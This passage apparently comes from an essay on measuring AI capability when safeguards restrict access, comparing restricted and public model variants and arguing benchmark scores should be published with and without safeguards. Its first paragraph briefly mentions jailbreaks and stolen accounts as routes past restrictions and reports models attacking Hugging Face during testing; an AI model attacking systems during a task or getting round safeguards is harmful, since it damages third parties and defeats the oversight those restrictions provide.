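Anyone assessing danger has to count the strongest model that exists, regardless of who is allowed to use it. An attacker who steals an approved account or finds a jailbreak gets much more capability than the public version offers. Fable 5 scored zero on two cyber tests, but the same model scored over 80% on both as Mythos 5, so a regulator who looked only at Fable 5's scores would underestimate it. Models can also cause harm without having any customers, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face during testing.

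Forecasters should count restricted models for a similar reason. Mythos Preview showed in April roughly what Anthropic would sell to the public in June, apart from the restricted subjects. Open-weight developers may take several months longer to reach that level, but people can use their models without being vetted. An index of public products would have given much less warning of both the June release and the open-weight models.

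Capability that a buyer can't use is worth nothing to that buyer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should ask how much of a model's capability its users receive. The formula gives a different result for each customer. A programmer whose requests are almost never blocked gets the full model. In June, a virologist whose requests were nearly always blocked was effectively using Opus 4.8, regardless of the model name shown in the menu. A penetration tester approved for Mythos should count the restricted model, because it is an ordinary product for that tester.

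This also means the top-ranked model can be the wrong one to buy. thezvi thought Fable 5 was "very obviously" the best model in June, but listed its biology blocks and data storage as reasons not to use it. Anthropic's own *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. In Anthropic's table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest AutomationBench score, 53.9% to Fable 5.2's 51.4%.

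*Claude's Benchmark Problems* is more pessimistic about measurement. It argues that a score without safeguards describes a model the public can't use, while a score with safeguards can change whenever Anthropic adjusts its classifiers. Both objections are correct, but they are reasons to publish the two scores together, with the date, the share of tasks blocked and the name of the fallback. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic published both scores and the date but not the blocked share or the fallback's name, so anyone estimating the blocked share had to guess how well the fallback performed.
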